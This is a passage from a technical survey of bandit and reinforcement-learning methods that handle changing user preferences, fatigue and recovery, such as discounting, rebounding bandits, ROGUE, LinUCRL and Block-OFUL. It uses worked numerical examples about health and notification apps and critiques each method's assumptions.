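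One person supplies too little data for most of these methods. Suppose the success rate of messages falls from 50% to 30% during the 900-round walking study. With the threshold from the DAL experiments, the test would typically need about 310 messages before the change and 310 after it. A fall from 60% to 20% would still require about 62 on each side. The contextual version needs more data because it keeps a separate record for every combination of context and action. In one simulation in the extended paper, DAL took 1,624 rounds on average to detect a change, or 1,030 with a better method of choosing forced actions. Those runs used only the forced rounds for detection, and DAL is faster when it also uses ordinary rounds. Forced rounds are also a problem when people may unsubscribe, because the app has to keep sending messages that are predicted to be unwelcome.

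### Correcting old data

Discarding old data is wasteful if the change follows a pattern. Naghdi and Baheri (2026), in *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits*, propose correcting past rewards instead. If an action's weights change by about δ̂ in every round, a reward from round s becomes

rₛ + (t − s) δ̂ᵀxₛ

in round t. A reward of 0.50 from 40 rounds ago, for an action that has been losing 0.005 a round, counts as 0.30 today. The algorithm gives older corrections less weight, because errors in the estimated trend grow with time. For seasonal change, it gives most weight to data from the same point in earlier cycles. For conditions that come and go, it stores what it learned under each and reloads it when that condition returns.

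The table shows total regret in five simulated tests, in each case against the best of four competitors.

| Type of change | Best competitor | Its regret | Flow-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | Sliding window | 51.0 | 43.8 |
| Repeating cycle | No forgetting | 344.1 | 172.2 |
| Three recurring conditions | Regular restarts | 140.6 | 57.6 |
| Trend with sudden changes | Sliding window | 385.7 | 272.0 |
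| Investment strategies | Discounting | 115.2 | 82.8 |

In the test with a repeating cycle, plain Thompson sampling beat every method that forgets old data, so forgetting did more harm than ignoring the change. The comparison favours the new algorithm because Naghdi and Baheri gave it the right kind of pattern to look for in each test, including the length of the cycle. The algorithm would probably do worse if its designer guessed the pattern wrongly.

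Other patterns can also reduce the amount of data needed. In *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Loh, Sinha and colleagues (2026) consider products whose demand rises and falls together, such as skis and snowboards, and use recent data on one to help update estimates for the other. They report 12.4% more clicks than competing algorithms on a Microsoft news dataset.

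### Discounting old preferences in language models

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, brought discounting to the training of language models. They started from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers where a person has marked the better one. For each pair, let h measure how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the original model. DPO minimises the sum of −log σ(h), where σ is the logistic function that turns any number into a probability. Their version, NS-DPO, minimises

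Σ γ^(T−t−1) · [−log σ(h)],

where t is the time of the judgement and T is the present. With monthly steps and γ = 0.9, a judgement from a year ago has 31% of the weight of last month's.

Son and colleagues simulated drift by labelling older and newer pairs with different reward models (programs that predict which answer people will prefer) or with the opinions of different groups. NS-DPO clearly outperformed methods that ignore time, and it matched DPO when there was no drift.

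These tests were designed so that the newest labels were the correct ones, which suits a society whose opinions are changing but not a rater at the end of a long shift. For the CIFAR-10H annotators whose accuracy fell during their session, discounting labels by their age in minutes would give the most weight to the least accurate ones. NS-DPO also trains on a fixed dataset, so its tests don't cover raters who change in response to the model.

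### When the learner causes the drift

In Wei and Luo's setting, the environment fixes all T reward functions before the learner begins. DAL's theory assumes that, between change points, each round's possible rewards are drawn independently. Russac and colleagues mention users' decaying attention, but as a more specific problem that others have studied. When a person reacts to the learner, the rewards in round t depend on the learner's earlier actions, so these guarantees no longer apply.

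DARLING extends DAL to Markov decision processes, where actions do have later effects. But these effects end with the episode, because the next episode's starting state doesn't depend on what the learner did. If each day is an episode, messages can tire a person between morning and evening, but the tiredness can't carry over to the next day.

Dynamic regret is also the wrong measure here because, like ordinary regret, it takes the learner's actual history as given. In the earlier example of a message that reduces later rewards, sending it every time has zero dynamic regret, although never sending it would give more total reward.

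The learner's own choices can also use up the variation budget. In the example where an option's reward is 0.9 when fresh and 0.3 when repeated, the best schedule alternates between the two options. The first option's reward then changes by 0.6 every round, so Δ is about 0.6T and the regret rate becomes 0.84T. No reward in the example exceeds 0.9, so a bound of that size guarantees almost nothing.

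Forgetting causes a further problem when people tire and recover. Suppose messages stop working after two weeks of steady use and work again after a two-week pause. A discounting learner keeps sending messages until their estimated reward falls below that of silence, by which time the person is worn out. During the pause, its data on messages lose weight, with only 3% left after two weeks at γ = 0.95. The exploration bonus for messages therefore grows until the learner tries one. The message works, so the learner resumes sending and wears the person out again.

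After a few such cycles, the log contains enough data to estimate how many messages a person tolerates and how long they take to recover. Discounting and restarts discard this information. A longer memory alone wouldn't help, since it would average the weeks when the person was tired with the weeks when they were rested. To use the pattern, the app needs a model of the person's state and a plan based on it.

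Flow-corrected Thompson sampling keeps more of the old data but models change as a function of time. If messages steadily lost their effect while the app was sending them, the algorithm predicts that the decline will continue during a pause, when the person is recovering. It might do better by storing "tired" and "rested" as two recurring conditions. Even then, it would choose the action with the best immediate reward in each condition, because it doesn't model how today's message affects tomorrow's tiredness.

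### When tracking is enough

Drift methods suit changes that the learner did not cause. If winter or a news event changes what people want, the best action in each round is the best the learner could have done, so dynamic regret is the right measure. A large service is often close to this case because each visitor sees few of its actions.

The change must also be slow compared with the rate at which data arrives. Suppose an app sends one person a message in every round, and the success rate falls steadily by 0.2 over six months. A window of about 170 rounds best balances noise against lag, with a standard error of 0.04 and a lag of 0.02. If the same fall takes two weeks, the best window is about 31 rounds, with a standard error of 0.09 and a lag of 0.04. Errors of that size would hide all but large differences between actions. Data from many users can reduce the noise when a change affects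 everyone at once, as winter does, but one person's fatigue depends on that person's own messages.

Some carry-over is tolerable as long as it doesn't change which action is best. Once a message's later harm exceeds its immediate benefit, tracking the immediate reward more accurately only makes the learner choose the wrong action more consistently.

In HeartSteps, the estimated effect of walking suggestions had faded to zero by around day 29. Ignoring noise, an average over all the data up to then would still put the effect at half its initial size, while discounting with γ = 0.95 would put it at about a seventh. Discounting would therefore let a learner stop sending useless suggestions much sooner, but it would not show whether sending fewer in the first weeks would have kept them working.

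## Models of fatigue and recovery for each option

A learner needs a model of how people tire and recover to find out whether sending fewer messages in the first weeks would keep the messages working for longer. The simplest models track each option separately, so the reward for a political cartoon depends on how often or how recently the person has seen political cartoons, and on nothing else in their history.

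These models differ in what they record about an option's past use.

| Record of past use | Average reward | Human response it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uses, n | μ(n) | Novelty that wears off for good, or a taste that grows |
| Rounds since the last use, d | μ(d) | Appetite that returns after a break |
| Decaying sum of past uses, s | b − λs | Satiation that builds up with repetition and fades with rest |

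In the last row, b is the option's reward when it is fresh, and λ sets how strongly satiation lowers it.

### Number of uses

In a rotting bandit, μ(n) falls or stays level with each use. For example, a riddle is less appealing once someone knows the answer. In a rising bandit, μ(n) grows with use, as when a listener acquires a taste for a genre.

Rotting rewards, which never increase as an option is used, are easy to plan for. A learner that knows the rewards can choose the option with the highest next reward in each round. Over T rounds, it collects the T largest rewards across all options, so this myopic choice is optimal. The total reward depends on how many times each option is used, but not on the order. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* can therefore write regret in terms of how often the learner and the best plan use each option.

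When rewards rise with repeated plays, the myopic choice can do badly. Suppose one genre always earns 0.5, while another starts at 0.3 and gains 0.02 with each play until it reaches 0.8. A myopic learner never plays the second genre. Over 100 rounds, playing only the second genre would earn 73.5, compared with 50 for the first. Over 15 rounds, the second would earn 6.6 and the first 7.5, so the right choice depends on how long the listener will stay.

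Neither model allows an option's reward to rise again, however long the learner leaves the option alone. Warlop, Lazaric and Mary (2018) raise this objection to such decaying models in *Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning*. The fading effect of walking suggestions in HeartSteps fits a rotting model and a model with recovery equally well, because the trial never tested a long pause.

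### Time since the last use

Three kinds of bandit make the reward depend on d, the number of rounds since the option's last use. In a recharging bandit, the reward grows with d at a slowing rate. A recovering bandit allows more general curves, which the learner has to estimate. In a blocking bandit, the option is unavailable for a fixed number of rounds after each use and then pays its full reward again. This might suit a customer who never buys the same product twice in a month. The reward also depends on d for the earlier option that paid 0.9 when fresh and 0.3 when repeated, with μ(1) = 0.3 and μ(d) = 0.9 for d > 1.

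Planning is difficult because the learner can choose only one option per round. If one option works best every second round and another every third, their ideal schedules clash once every six rounds, and the learner has to use one of them earlier or later than is ideal. With many options, finding the best schedule is NP-hard even when the learner knows every recovery curve, so no efficient general method is known.

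*Dynamic Planning and Learning under Recovering Rewards* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2021) allows recovery curves of any shape and lets the learner use several options at once. The journal version, *Offline Planning and Online Learning Under Recovering Rewards*, simplifies planning by scheduling each option at a fixed interval, such as every third round, and choosing all the intervals together.

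A model based only on d, the time since an option was last used, doesn't account for how many times in a row it was used. If someone saw a political cartoon in the last round, the model predicts the same reward for the next one whether it would be their second in a row or their eleventh.

### Rebounding bandits

Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, let satiation accumulate. Each option has a satiation level s, which starts at zero and, after the option's first use, follows

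sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₁) + zₜ₋₁.

Here uₜ₋₁ is 1 if the learner used the option in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The retention factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much satiation carries over from one round to the next, and z is random noise. Using the option earns b − λsₜ.

Without noise, four comics in a row from a series with b = 8, λ = 3 and γ = 0.5 earn rewards of 8, 6.5, 5.75 and about 5.4. If the run continued indefinitely, the reward would approach 5 per comic. A three-round pause after the fourth comic brings the reward back to about 7.6. If the learner used the series every second round, it would earn 7 each time in the long run.

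Planning is hard even if the learner knows all these numbers and there is no noise. Two uses of the same option g rounds apart reduce the reward by λγᵍ, so the value of using an option now depends on all its past and future uses. Five options and 30 rounds give about 10²¹ possible schedules. In one such test, an optimisation program took 1,610 seconds to find the best schedule.

It takes less computation to plan for a window of only w rounds, carry out that plan and then plan again. In the same test, every window length from 1 to 15 rounds took less than two seconds and gave a similar total reward. Leqi and colleagues bound the loss from planning in windows. For options like the comic series above, the loss is at most 6 points per window, which is less than the reward for one fresh comic.

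A window of one round gives the myopic policy, which Leqi and colleagues call greedy. They prove it is optimal when all options have the same b, λ and γ and there is no noise. In that case, the greedy policy rotates through the options, and the learner doesn't need to know the three values.

When the options differ, the greedy policy can reuse a favourite too soon. Suppose the favourite is worth 5.75 when fresh and another option is worth 5, with λ = 1, γ = 0.5 and three rounds to play. The greedy policy uses the favourite twice, earning 5.75 and 5.25, and then earns 5 from either option, for a total of 16. Using the other option in the second round earns 5, which is 0.25 less than the greedy policy earns in that round, but the favourite recovers to 5.5 by the third round, so the total is 16.25.

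### Explore, estimate, plan

When the learner doesn't know b, λ and γ, it has to learn them from the person's reactions. The paper's algorithm, Explore-Estimate-Plan, does this in three stages:

1. Use each option many times in a row, spending about T^(2/3) rounds on this in total.
2. For each option, take the first reward as b and record how far each later reward falls below it. Under the model, each drop equals γ times the previous drop, plus λγ, plus noise. A least-squares fit therefore gives γ as the slope and λ as the intercept divided by the slope.
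3. Plan w rounds ahead with these estimates, carry out the plan and repeat.

In the comic example, the drops are 0, 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625. Each drop after the first is half the previous one plus 1.5, so γ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5/0.5 = 3. The learner repeats each option without breaks because the relationship between consecutive drops changes with the gap between uses.

For K options and T rounds, the algorithm's regret is of order √K · T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. Regret is measured against a benchmark that starts each window from the satiation the learner has caused so far and follows the best plan for the next w rounds. Setting w = 1 gives ordinary regret, while w = T covers the whole period. For values in between, the benchmark accounts for the harm an action causes later in the same window, but not in later windows.

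In a study of 900 rounds with five options, the exploration stage would show each option about 19 times in a row, and some people would leave before it ended. The algorithm also assumes that the first reward reveals b exactly, because all the noise in the model is in the satiation level. A real person's first rating is as noisy as any other, and an error in it would affect every drop the learner calculates. Leqi and colleagues tested the algorithm only in simulations that followed their own model, with five options and up to 400 rounds.

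Since λ can't be negative, repetition never raises the average reward in this model. If heavy comics readers really prefer the same series in a block, as they appeared to in the field test, the model can't represent that preference.

### ROGUE

Mintz, Aswani and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, had earlier proposed a more flexible model called ROGUE, for "reducing or gaining unknown efficacy". Each option has a state x that follows

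xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + K,

within fixed limits. The average reward is g(θ, xₜ), where θ is the option's lasting effect and g could be, for example, a curve that turns the state into a probability of responding. With a negative B, each use wears the state down, while K builds it up again.

The learner has to estimate θ and the starting state, but it must be given A, B and K, so the designer has to know how quickly people tire and recover before the app sends its first message.

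The ROGUE-UCB algorithm chooses the option whose current reward could plausibly be highest. Mintz and colleagues prove that its regret grows only as log T under suitable conditions. This is much slower growth than T^(2/3), but Leqi and colleagues point out that the bound concerns instantaneous regret, the w = 1 case, which doesn't credit waiting for a better option to recover. In a simulation Mintz and colleagues ran with parameters from a physical activity trial, daily messages chosen by their algorithm produced about 1,000 more steps a day than those chosen by competing algorithms. The simulated people followed a ROGUE model, so the algorithm's assumptions about how they would react were correct.

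Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025), in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, developed a Thompson sampling version, ROGUE-TS, with regret of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. They fitted a simulator to a workplace trial in which, every 30 minutes, office workers received a prompt to stand, a prompt to move or no message. They report that ROGUE-TS gained almost one more minute of standing per half hour than the next best algorithm. But they also say its regret was still approaching ROGUE-UCB's after 1,000 rounds, so it is unclear which of the two did better.

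Their main concern is that a learner may stop trying an option before researchers can measure its effect. They therefore give every option a minimum probability in every round. Part of this minimum pays for separating an option's lasting effect from the person's unknown starting state, and it equals

(1 + |A|) / (T · |1 − |A||).

If the state changes slowly (A = 0.9) and T = 90, this part of the minimum alone is 0.21. With three options, choosing entirely at random gives each a probability of 0.33, so this leaves little room for personalisation. Recruiting more people reduces only the rest of the minimum, whereas a longer study reduces both parts.

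### Turning recent choices into a Markov decision process

Warlop and colleagues avoid the hidden state by calculating satiation directly from the learner's log. Their measure, called recency, looks back over the last w rounds and adds 1/τ for each use of the option τ rounds ago. With w = 10, recency is 1 if the only use was in the previous round, 0.5 if it was two rounds ago and 2.93 if the learner used the option in all ten rounds. The average reward of option a is a polynomial in its recency ρ,

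r = θₐ,₀ + θₐ,₁ρ + θₐ,₂ρ² + … + θₐ,dρᵈ,

with weights that the learner has to estimate. A polynomial can rise before it falls, so the model allows for people who warm to something before they tire of it.

The last w choices serve as the state of a Markov decision process. Each action removes the oldest choice from the state and adds the newest, so the learner knows how every action changes the state and has to learn only the rewards. With K options there are Kʷ states, but each option has only d + 1 weights, and the learner can use data from one state to predict rewards in another.

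Their algorithm, LinUCRL, estimates the weights by ridge regression and adds a confidence bonus, as LinUCB does. It then plans with these optimistic rewards, repeatedly updating a value u for every state s:

u(s) ← maxₐ [ r(s, a) + u(next state) ].

The resulting policy settles into a repeating cycle of options. LinUCRL follows this policy until it has doubled its data on one option, then re-estimates the weights and plans again.

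Over T rounds, LinUCRL's regret against the best policy's long-run average reward grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. This benchmark includes all the later effects of each choice, whereas LinUCB is compared only with the best immediate choices. With K options, the memory length w matters mainly through a term that grows more slowly, Kw log₂(8T/K). But with two options, a memory of ten rounds and T = 900, that term is 236, more than a quarter of the maximum total reward if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

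### Film ratings and advertising logs

Warlop and colleagues checked the model on 100,000 film ratings from MovieLens. They sorted each user's ratings by time and calculated the average rating for each level of recency. Ratings for comedies, action films and thrillers fell as recency rose. Ratings for dramas first rose and then fell, so a straight line explained none of the variation in their averages, while a fifth-degree polynomial explained 86%.

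These figures are averages over many users, so they don't show how well the model predicts one person's ratings. The timestamps record when people submitted ratings, which may be long after they saw the film. Users also chose what to rate, so the pattern could arise without boredom, for instance if people rated their favourite action films first.

The researchers then built a simulator from these data, with ten genres and a memory of five rounds. The table shows average ratings over four runs. UCRL is a general algorithm for Markov decision processes that learns about each of the 100,000 states separately.

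| Method | After 200 rounds | After 2,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL | 3.330 | 3.327 |
| LinUCB | 3.284 | 3.430 |
| LinUCRL | 3.486 | 3.540 |
| Greedy, with known rewards | 3.538 | 3.536 |
| Best plan, with known rewards | 3.551 | 3.555 |

LinUCRL finished 0.110 ahead of LinUCB. But when the rewards were known, planning beat greedy choice by only 0.019, so most of LinUCRL's lead must come from something else, such as how the two algorithms explore.

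Planning mattered more in a second test, based on 15 days of advertising data from Criteo. The company had shown each user advertisements from two recommendation systems, A and B, in varying proportions. From 350 million records, the researchers estimated each system's click rate after every possible sequence of ten past choices, without assuming that the rates followed a polynomial. They then ran the algorithms on these estimated rates, not on live users.

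Always using B produced 46% more clicks than always using A. Choosing greedily with known click rates produced 61% more than always using A, and the best plan produced 95% more. LinUCRL averaged 67% more than always using A over 2,000 rounds, and the policy it had learned by the end produced 76% more.

Each sequence has about 340,000 records on average, so random error is probably not the main problem. However, different sequences may have been shown to different kinds of people. If keen shoppers tended to see one mix of A and B and reluctant shoppers another, the simulator would treat the difference between them as an effect of the mix. A planner would then try to make reluctant shoppers respond like keen ones by changing the order of their advertisements.

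### Duolingo's reminders

The language-learning app Duolingo has used a recovery model on its live service. Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo: the AI behind the meme* (2020) describes how the company chose among pre-written daily reminders, counting a reminder as successful when the learner completed a lesson. The company's engineers analysed about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days and confirmed that a reminder worked better when the learner hadn't seen it before. Duolingo Research has published the data, which include the reminder each user received and whether the user responded within two hours.

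Yancey and Settles (2020) present the method in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*. "Sleeping" means some options are not always available. For example, some reminders make sense only on Mondays, and others only for people who have bet on keeping their daily streak. People with long streaks often do a lesson whatever the reminder says, so the algorithm compares each reminder only with others that the same kind of learner could have received.

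"Recovering" refers to a penalty for recent use. If a learner last saw a reminder d days ago, its score becomes

score − c · 2^(−d/h),

where c is the full penalty and h is its half-life in days. With a half-life of ten days, half the penalty remains after ten days and a quarter after twenty. The company borrowed this curve from its model of how people forget words. The penalty depends only on the time since the last use, and the algorithm favours reminders with high current scores without planning ahead.

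Duolingo tested the algorithm on a service that sends millions of reminders a day. Yancey and Settles report that it raised daily active users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%. The increase in daily users is small partly because many people would have practised anyway. Both figures are for the whole algorithm, which also learned which reminders suited learners of each language, so they don't show how much the recency penalty contributed.

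Later systems also decide whether to send a notification. *Is now a good time?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to time notifications at Twitter, where too many could lead people to turn them off. The method improved user retention in a live experiment. *Production notification systems*, an online overview, notes that sending fewer notifications can increase the share people open while reducing the number of people who use the app each day. It also lists two systems from 2026. LinkedIn's BanditLP combines Thompson sampling with a large optimisation program to allocate emails, and Kuaishou's PushGen uses a language model to write notifications and a learned reward model to rank them.

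### When one option tires people of the others

In all these models, using one option does not change the rewards of the others. Leqi and colleagues give an example where this assumption can fail: a diner who has eaten too often at one pizzeria also avoids another. Hwang and colleagues also consider such models poorly suited to problems where one action affects the rewards of many related actions.

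A rebounding model that tracks satiation separately for each option can greatly overestimate rewards. Suppose an app rotates five wordings of the same walking suggestion, each with the values from the comic example (b = 8, λ = 3 and γ = 0.5). The model predicts a reward of 7.9 per message because each wording has four rounds to recover between uses. But if people tire of being told to walk, whatever the wording, satiation builds up across all five and the reward settles at 5.

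The same problem would distort what Explore-Estimate-Plan learns. It tries the options one after another, so the person has already sat through four long runs when it reaches the fifth. If they are tired, their first response to the fifth option will be poor, and the algorithm will underestimate how attractive that option is when fresh.

An app with only one kind of message can avoid the problem by keeping a single decaying sum of past messages, as the dosage variable in HeartSteps V2 does. An app with several kinds could treat them all as one option, but it would lose the benefit of variety. To represent both this benefit and fatigue across options, the model has to let each option add to a shared fatigue as well as to its own.

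## Models of a shared hidden state

A model can include both general fatigue and satiation with each option if it describes the person by several numbers. For the app with five wordings of a walking suggestion, the model needs six numbers: one for general fatigue with being told to walk and one for satiation with each wording. Each round, all six numbers halve, and a message then adds 0.5 to general fatigue and 0.5 to satiation with its own wording. A message earns 8, minus 1 for each unit of general fatigue and 2 for each unit of satiation with its wording. The reward per message settles at 5 if the app repeats one wording and at about 6.9 if it rotates all five. Pausing would also help, because a message to a fully rested person earns 8.

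The six entries together are the person's state. Its general form is

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ,

where xₜ is the state, uₜ is a list of numbers describing the action, and wₜ stands for random shocks such as a bad night. The matrix A sets how much of each entry lasts into the next round and how the entries affect one another, and B sets how far each action moves them. The learner usually knows neither matrix and sees only rewards, so the state is hidden.

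### When effects add up

Mussi, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Dynamical Linear Bandits*, study the simplest link between this state and the reward:

yₜ = ωᵀxₜ + θᵀuₜ + noise.

Here θ is the immediate effect of the action and ω is the effect of the state. A tired person's reward drops by the same amount whatever the app does, so the effects of different actions add up.

Suppose a message immediately adds 0.2 to the reward and creates one unit of tiredness, which halves every round and lowers later rewards by 0.15 per unit. The later loss is 0.15 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.30, so each message lowers the total reward by 0.10. This figure doesn't depend on when the app sends other messages, so spacing them out can't help and the app should send none. Mussi and colleagues prove more generally that no policy has a higher long-run average reward than the best single action used in every round. Over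 a fixed period, this can fail near the end. In the last round of a study, for example, the app should send a message because the harm comes after the study is over.

The DynLin-UCB algorithm plays each chosen action until the state has almost settled, then passes only the last reward to an ordinary linear bandit. The designer supplies ρ, an upper limit below 1 on how slowly the state fades. With ρ = 0.5, the algorithm plays the hundredth chosen action for seven rounds. For actions described by d numbers, regret over T rounds is of order d√T/(1 − ρ)^(3/2), ignoring logarithms.

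This is better than the T^(2/3) regret of batching for general limited memory. The proof that T^(2/3) is unavoidable used a drift that linked rounds half the period apart. Here, the random shocks fade, like the effects of actions, and average out.

In one simulation, Mussi and colleagues divided a budget of 1.5 among three advertising platforms, with at most 1 for each. Each unit spent on the first had no immediate effect but added 0.56 in the long run, while each unit spent on the second added 0.50, all of it immediately. The best split earns 0.81 a round and the myopic split 0.78. Over a million rounds, LinUCB settled on the myopic split. So did the version that discounts old data, which performed best with almost no discounting. DynLin-UCB's regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, T.

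It was also the only algorithm to approach the best budget in a simulator based on two years of Facebook, Google and Bing campaigns, with €5 million of spending. The researchers built the simulator by fitting their own linear model to the data, so the test doesn't show whether real customers behave as the model assumes.

Because the best plan is always a single action, this model can't represent a taste for variety. If ten political cartoons in a row lower the score of the next political cartoon, they lower the score of a family strip by just as much.

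### When the order matters

Choi, Sattar and colleagues (2025), in *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics*, let the state change the value of each action differently. Their reward is bilinear, which means that it multiplies the action by the state:

rₜ = uₜᵀCxₜ + noise.

Take a reader who sees one comic per round, either a political cartoon (u = +1) or a family strip (u = −1). Without noise, let

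xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + uₜ and rₜ = −0.3uₜxₜ,

where r is the score relative to the reader's usual score. The state is positive after a run of political cartoons and negative after a run of family strips. The table compares the first five rounds of two schedules.

| Round | State, political every time | Reward | State, alternating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.30 | 1 | +0.30 |
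| 3 | 1.5 | −0.45 | −0.5 | +0.15 |
| 4 | 1.75 | −0.53 | 0.75 | +0.23 |
| 5 | 1.88 | −0.56 | −0.63 | +0.19 |

In the long run, showing only political cartoons or only family strips gives an average reward of −0.6 per round. Alternating between the two gives +0.2, the highest possible average. The natural benchmark is therefore the best sequence of actions, as in complete policy regret.

The learner can find that sequence without ever seeing the state. Replacing xₜ by the actions that produced it gives

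rₜ = −0.3uₜuₜ₋₁ − 0.15uₜuₜ₋₂ − 0.075uₜuₜ₋₃ − …

The reward is now a weighted sum of products of the current action and earlier ones. Because the learner's actions are known, it can estimate the weights by least squares. In general, the weight for an action s rounds ago is the matrix CAˢ⁻¹B. The learner needs only these weights, which engineers call Markov parameters, not A, B and C separately.

Choi and colleagues estimate the weights with an explore-then-commit algorithm, much like Explore-Estimate-Plan for satiation. It acts at random for H rounds, fits the weights, plans the whole remaining sequence and follows that plan. Exploration adds about H to regret, and errors in the weights add about 1/√H in each later round, or T/√H overall. The two amounts are equal when H is of order T^(2/3), so regret is of that order too. In a 900-round study, this would mean about 93 random rounds, or 19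 days. Rewards that arrive after the algorithm commits can't change the plan, even if they show that the estimates were wrong.

### Whole blocks as options

Block-OFUL, the algorithm of Hwang and colleagues, keeps learning throughout. It relies on the effects of old actions fading. In the comics example, each weight is half the one before, so the learner can ignore actions more than m rounds old. With m = 5, the ignored weights add up to 0.019, which is the most they can change any one reward.

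The algorithm divides time into blocks of m + L rounds and treats each possible sequence of actions for a block as one option. The first m rounds are a warm-up. In the remaining L rounds, all the actions that still matter lie inside the block, so the expected reward hardly depends on what the learner did before it. This restores the assumption behind the linear bandit guarantees that there is a fixed relationship between each option and its average reward, except that the options are now blocks of actions instead of single actions.

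Each block proceeds as follows:

1. Compute a score for every possible block, using the weights estimated so far.
2. Carry out the block with the highest score from start to finish.
3. Discard the first m rewards and use the other L to update the weights.

The score adds up, over the last L rounds of the block,

φⱼᵀθ̂ + α√(φⱼᵀV⁻¹φⱼ).

θ̂ contains the estimated weights, and φⱼ contains the products of action j with each of the m actions before it. As in LinUCB, the second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and V records how much data the learner has on each combination of products.

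Suppose the learner has mostly alternated the two comics. The five products were then −1, +1, −1, +1 and −1, so the learner can estimate the reward of alternating but not the five separate weights. A block that shows each comic twice before switching has different products and therefore a large bonus. The learner tries it, earns only about 0.12 a round, and returns to alternating.

With suitable block lengths, this method has regret of order √T. There are about √T blocks, each with a short warm-up, so the warm-ups add about √T regret in total. Learning also adds about √T, as in an ordinary linear bandit, because the learner can earn reward from the same blocks that improve its estimates. Explore-then-commit has regret of order T^(2/3) because it learns and earns reward in separate phases.

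Hwang and colleagues compared the two algorithms on simulated problems with a four-entry state and eight possible actions. Block-OFUL collected reward faster in both settings, and its lead grew most when the state faded slowly. It also did better in tests where actions affected rewards only after a delay.

### What the √T guarantee requires

The guarantee requires stability, meaning that the effect of every action must eventually fade away. Someone who unsubscribes for good violates this condition.

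It also needs a suitable m, which depends on how quickly people recover. Hwang and colleagues set

m = log T / (2 log(1/ρ)).

For the comics example with 900 rounds, m is 5 and the formula for L gives 15. At five rounds a day, the study would have 45 blocks of four days each. If 90% of the state, rather than half, lasted into the next round, tiredness would halve in a little over a day, but m would be 32 and the formula would give a negative L. For a person who takes weeks to recover, 900 rounds are far too few for the recommended settings.

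A designer can use a shorter memory and accept some error. In one simulation, Hwang and colleagues set m to 8, although the slowest-decaying part of the state kept 95% of its strength each round. About two thirds of that part remained after eight rounds, but the algorithm beat explore-then-commit. With a shorter memory, the algorithm's regret bound includes a term for the ignored effects in every round.

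Even with the recommended settings, the bound is too loose to be of much use for one person. In the comics example, its main terms come to about 370 over 900 rounds, before constants and logarithms are included, while choosing comics at random would lose only about 180 compared with alternating.

Finding the best-scoring block is another obstacle. The theorem assumes that the learner always finds it. With two comics and 20 rounds, there are about a million blocks, which a computer can check. The simulation with slow fading had eight actions and blocks of 44 rounds, which gives about 5 × 10³⁹ blocks, too many to check. The simulations instead started from random blocks and changed one entry at a time for as long as the score rose, which can miss the best block.

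Choi and colleagues show that planning is NP-hard even when the learner knows all the weights. In problems of up to 16 rounds, where they could check every possible sequence, their approximate method came very close to the best one.

The benchmark is the best sequence fixed in advance, which can't react to the person. Suppose outside events alone determine whether a reader is in the mood for politics. Every fixed sequence then averages zero, so a learner that picks comics at random has no regret. An app that could tell the reader's mood would do better by matching each comic to it. Block-OFUL can adjust only between blocks, so a reader who turns against politics on Monday may have to wait until Friday for the app to respond. Choi and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues both leave feedback-dependent policies for future work.

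### When the memory has a fixed length

The block method comes from *Linear Bandits with Memory* (2023), which assumes that actions stop mattering after exactly m rounds. In this model, recent actions change the person's preferences θ through a matrix, so the average reward of action u is

uᵀ(I + Σₛ uₛuₛᵀ)^κ θ,

where the sum covers the last m actions. A negative κ represents satiation and a positive one a growing taste. With κ = −0.5, three recent uses of an action described by a vector of length 1 halve its reward. They leave unrelated actions unchanged and affect similar ones in part, so a reader who is tired of one office strip may also be less keen on another.

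The original analysis gave regret of order T^(3/4). *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory* (Ann, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to √T without changing the algorithm. The learner chooses all the actions in a block together, but the earlier proof treated them as if they were chosen one after another with new information each time. Counting the block as a single decision gives a tighter bound. The paper also extends the method to rewards such as clicks, whose probability can't be linear because it must stay between 0 and 1.

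Liu and Jia's algorithm, RSM-LinUCB, does not use fixed blocks. It plans over the last M actions and keeps each plan until a measure of the information in its data has doubled. This happens only about d log T times, where d is the number of unknown weights. A new plan may start from an unfavourable history, but that history stops affecting rewards after M rounds. Memory therefore adds a regret term proportional to M, up to logarithmic factors, instead of multiplying the √T term.

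Liu and Jia's model treats the effect of the last M actions as known, so a designer would have to know how a person tires, though not what the person likes. In simulations, RSM-LinUCB had at least 61% lower regret than competing algorithms. Their other tests involved storing data for language models, not human reactions.

### Separating the request from the response

Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, avoid the problem of a hidden state by asking people about it. They consider health apps that recommend at most one treatment a day, such as a short walk. A daily check-in measures the patient's engagement, meaning their current capacity to follow recommendations. If the app recommends treatment i, engagement follows

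xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + bᵢ + cᵢdₜ + noise,

where dₜ is 1 if the patient complies and 0 otherwise. The effect of being asked is bᵢ, and the effect of complying is cᵢ. A request can be a burden even if the patient ignores it, while completing a task can be tiring or build a habit. Engagement in turn affects compliance through the logistic function:

chance of complying = 1 / (1 + e^(−(xₜ + μᵢ))).

A higher μᵢ means an easier treatment.

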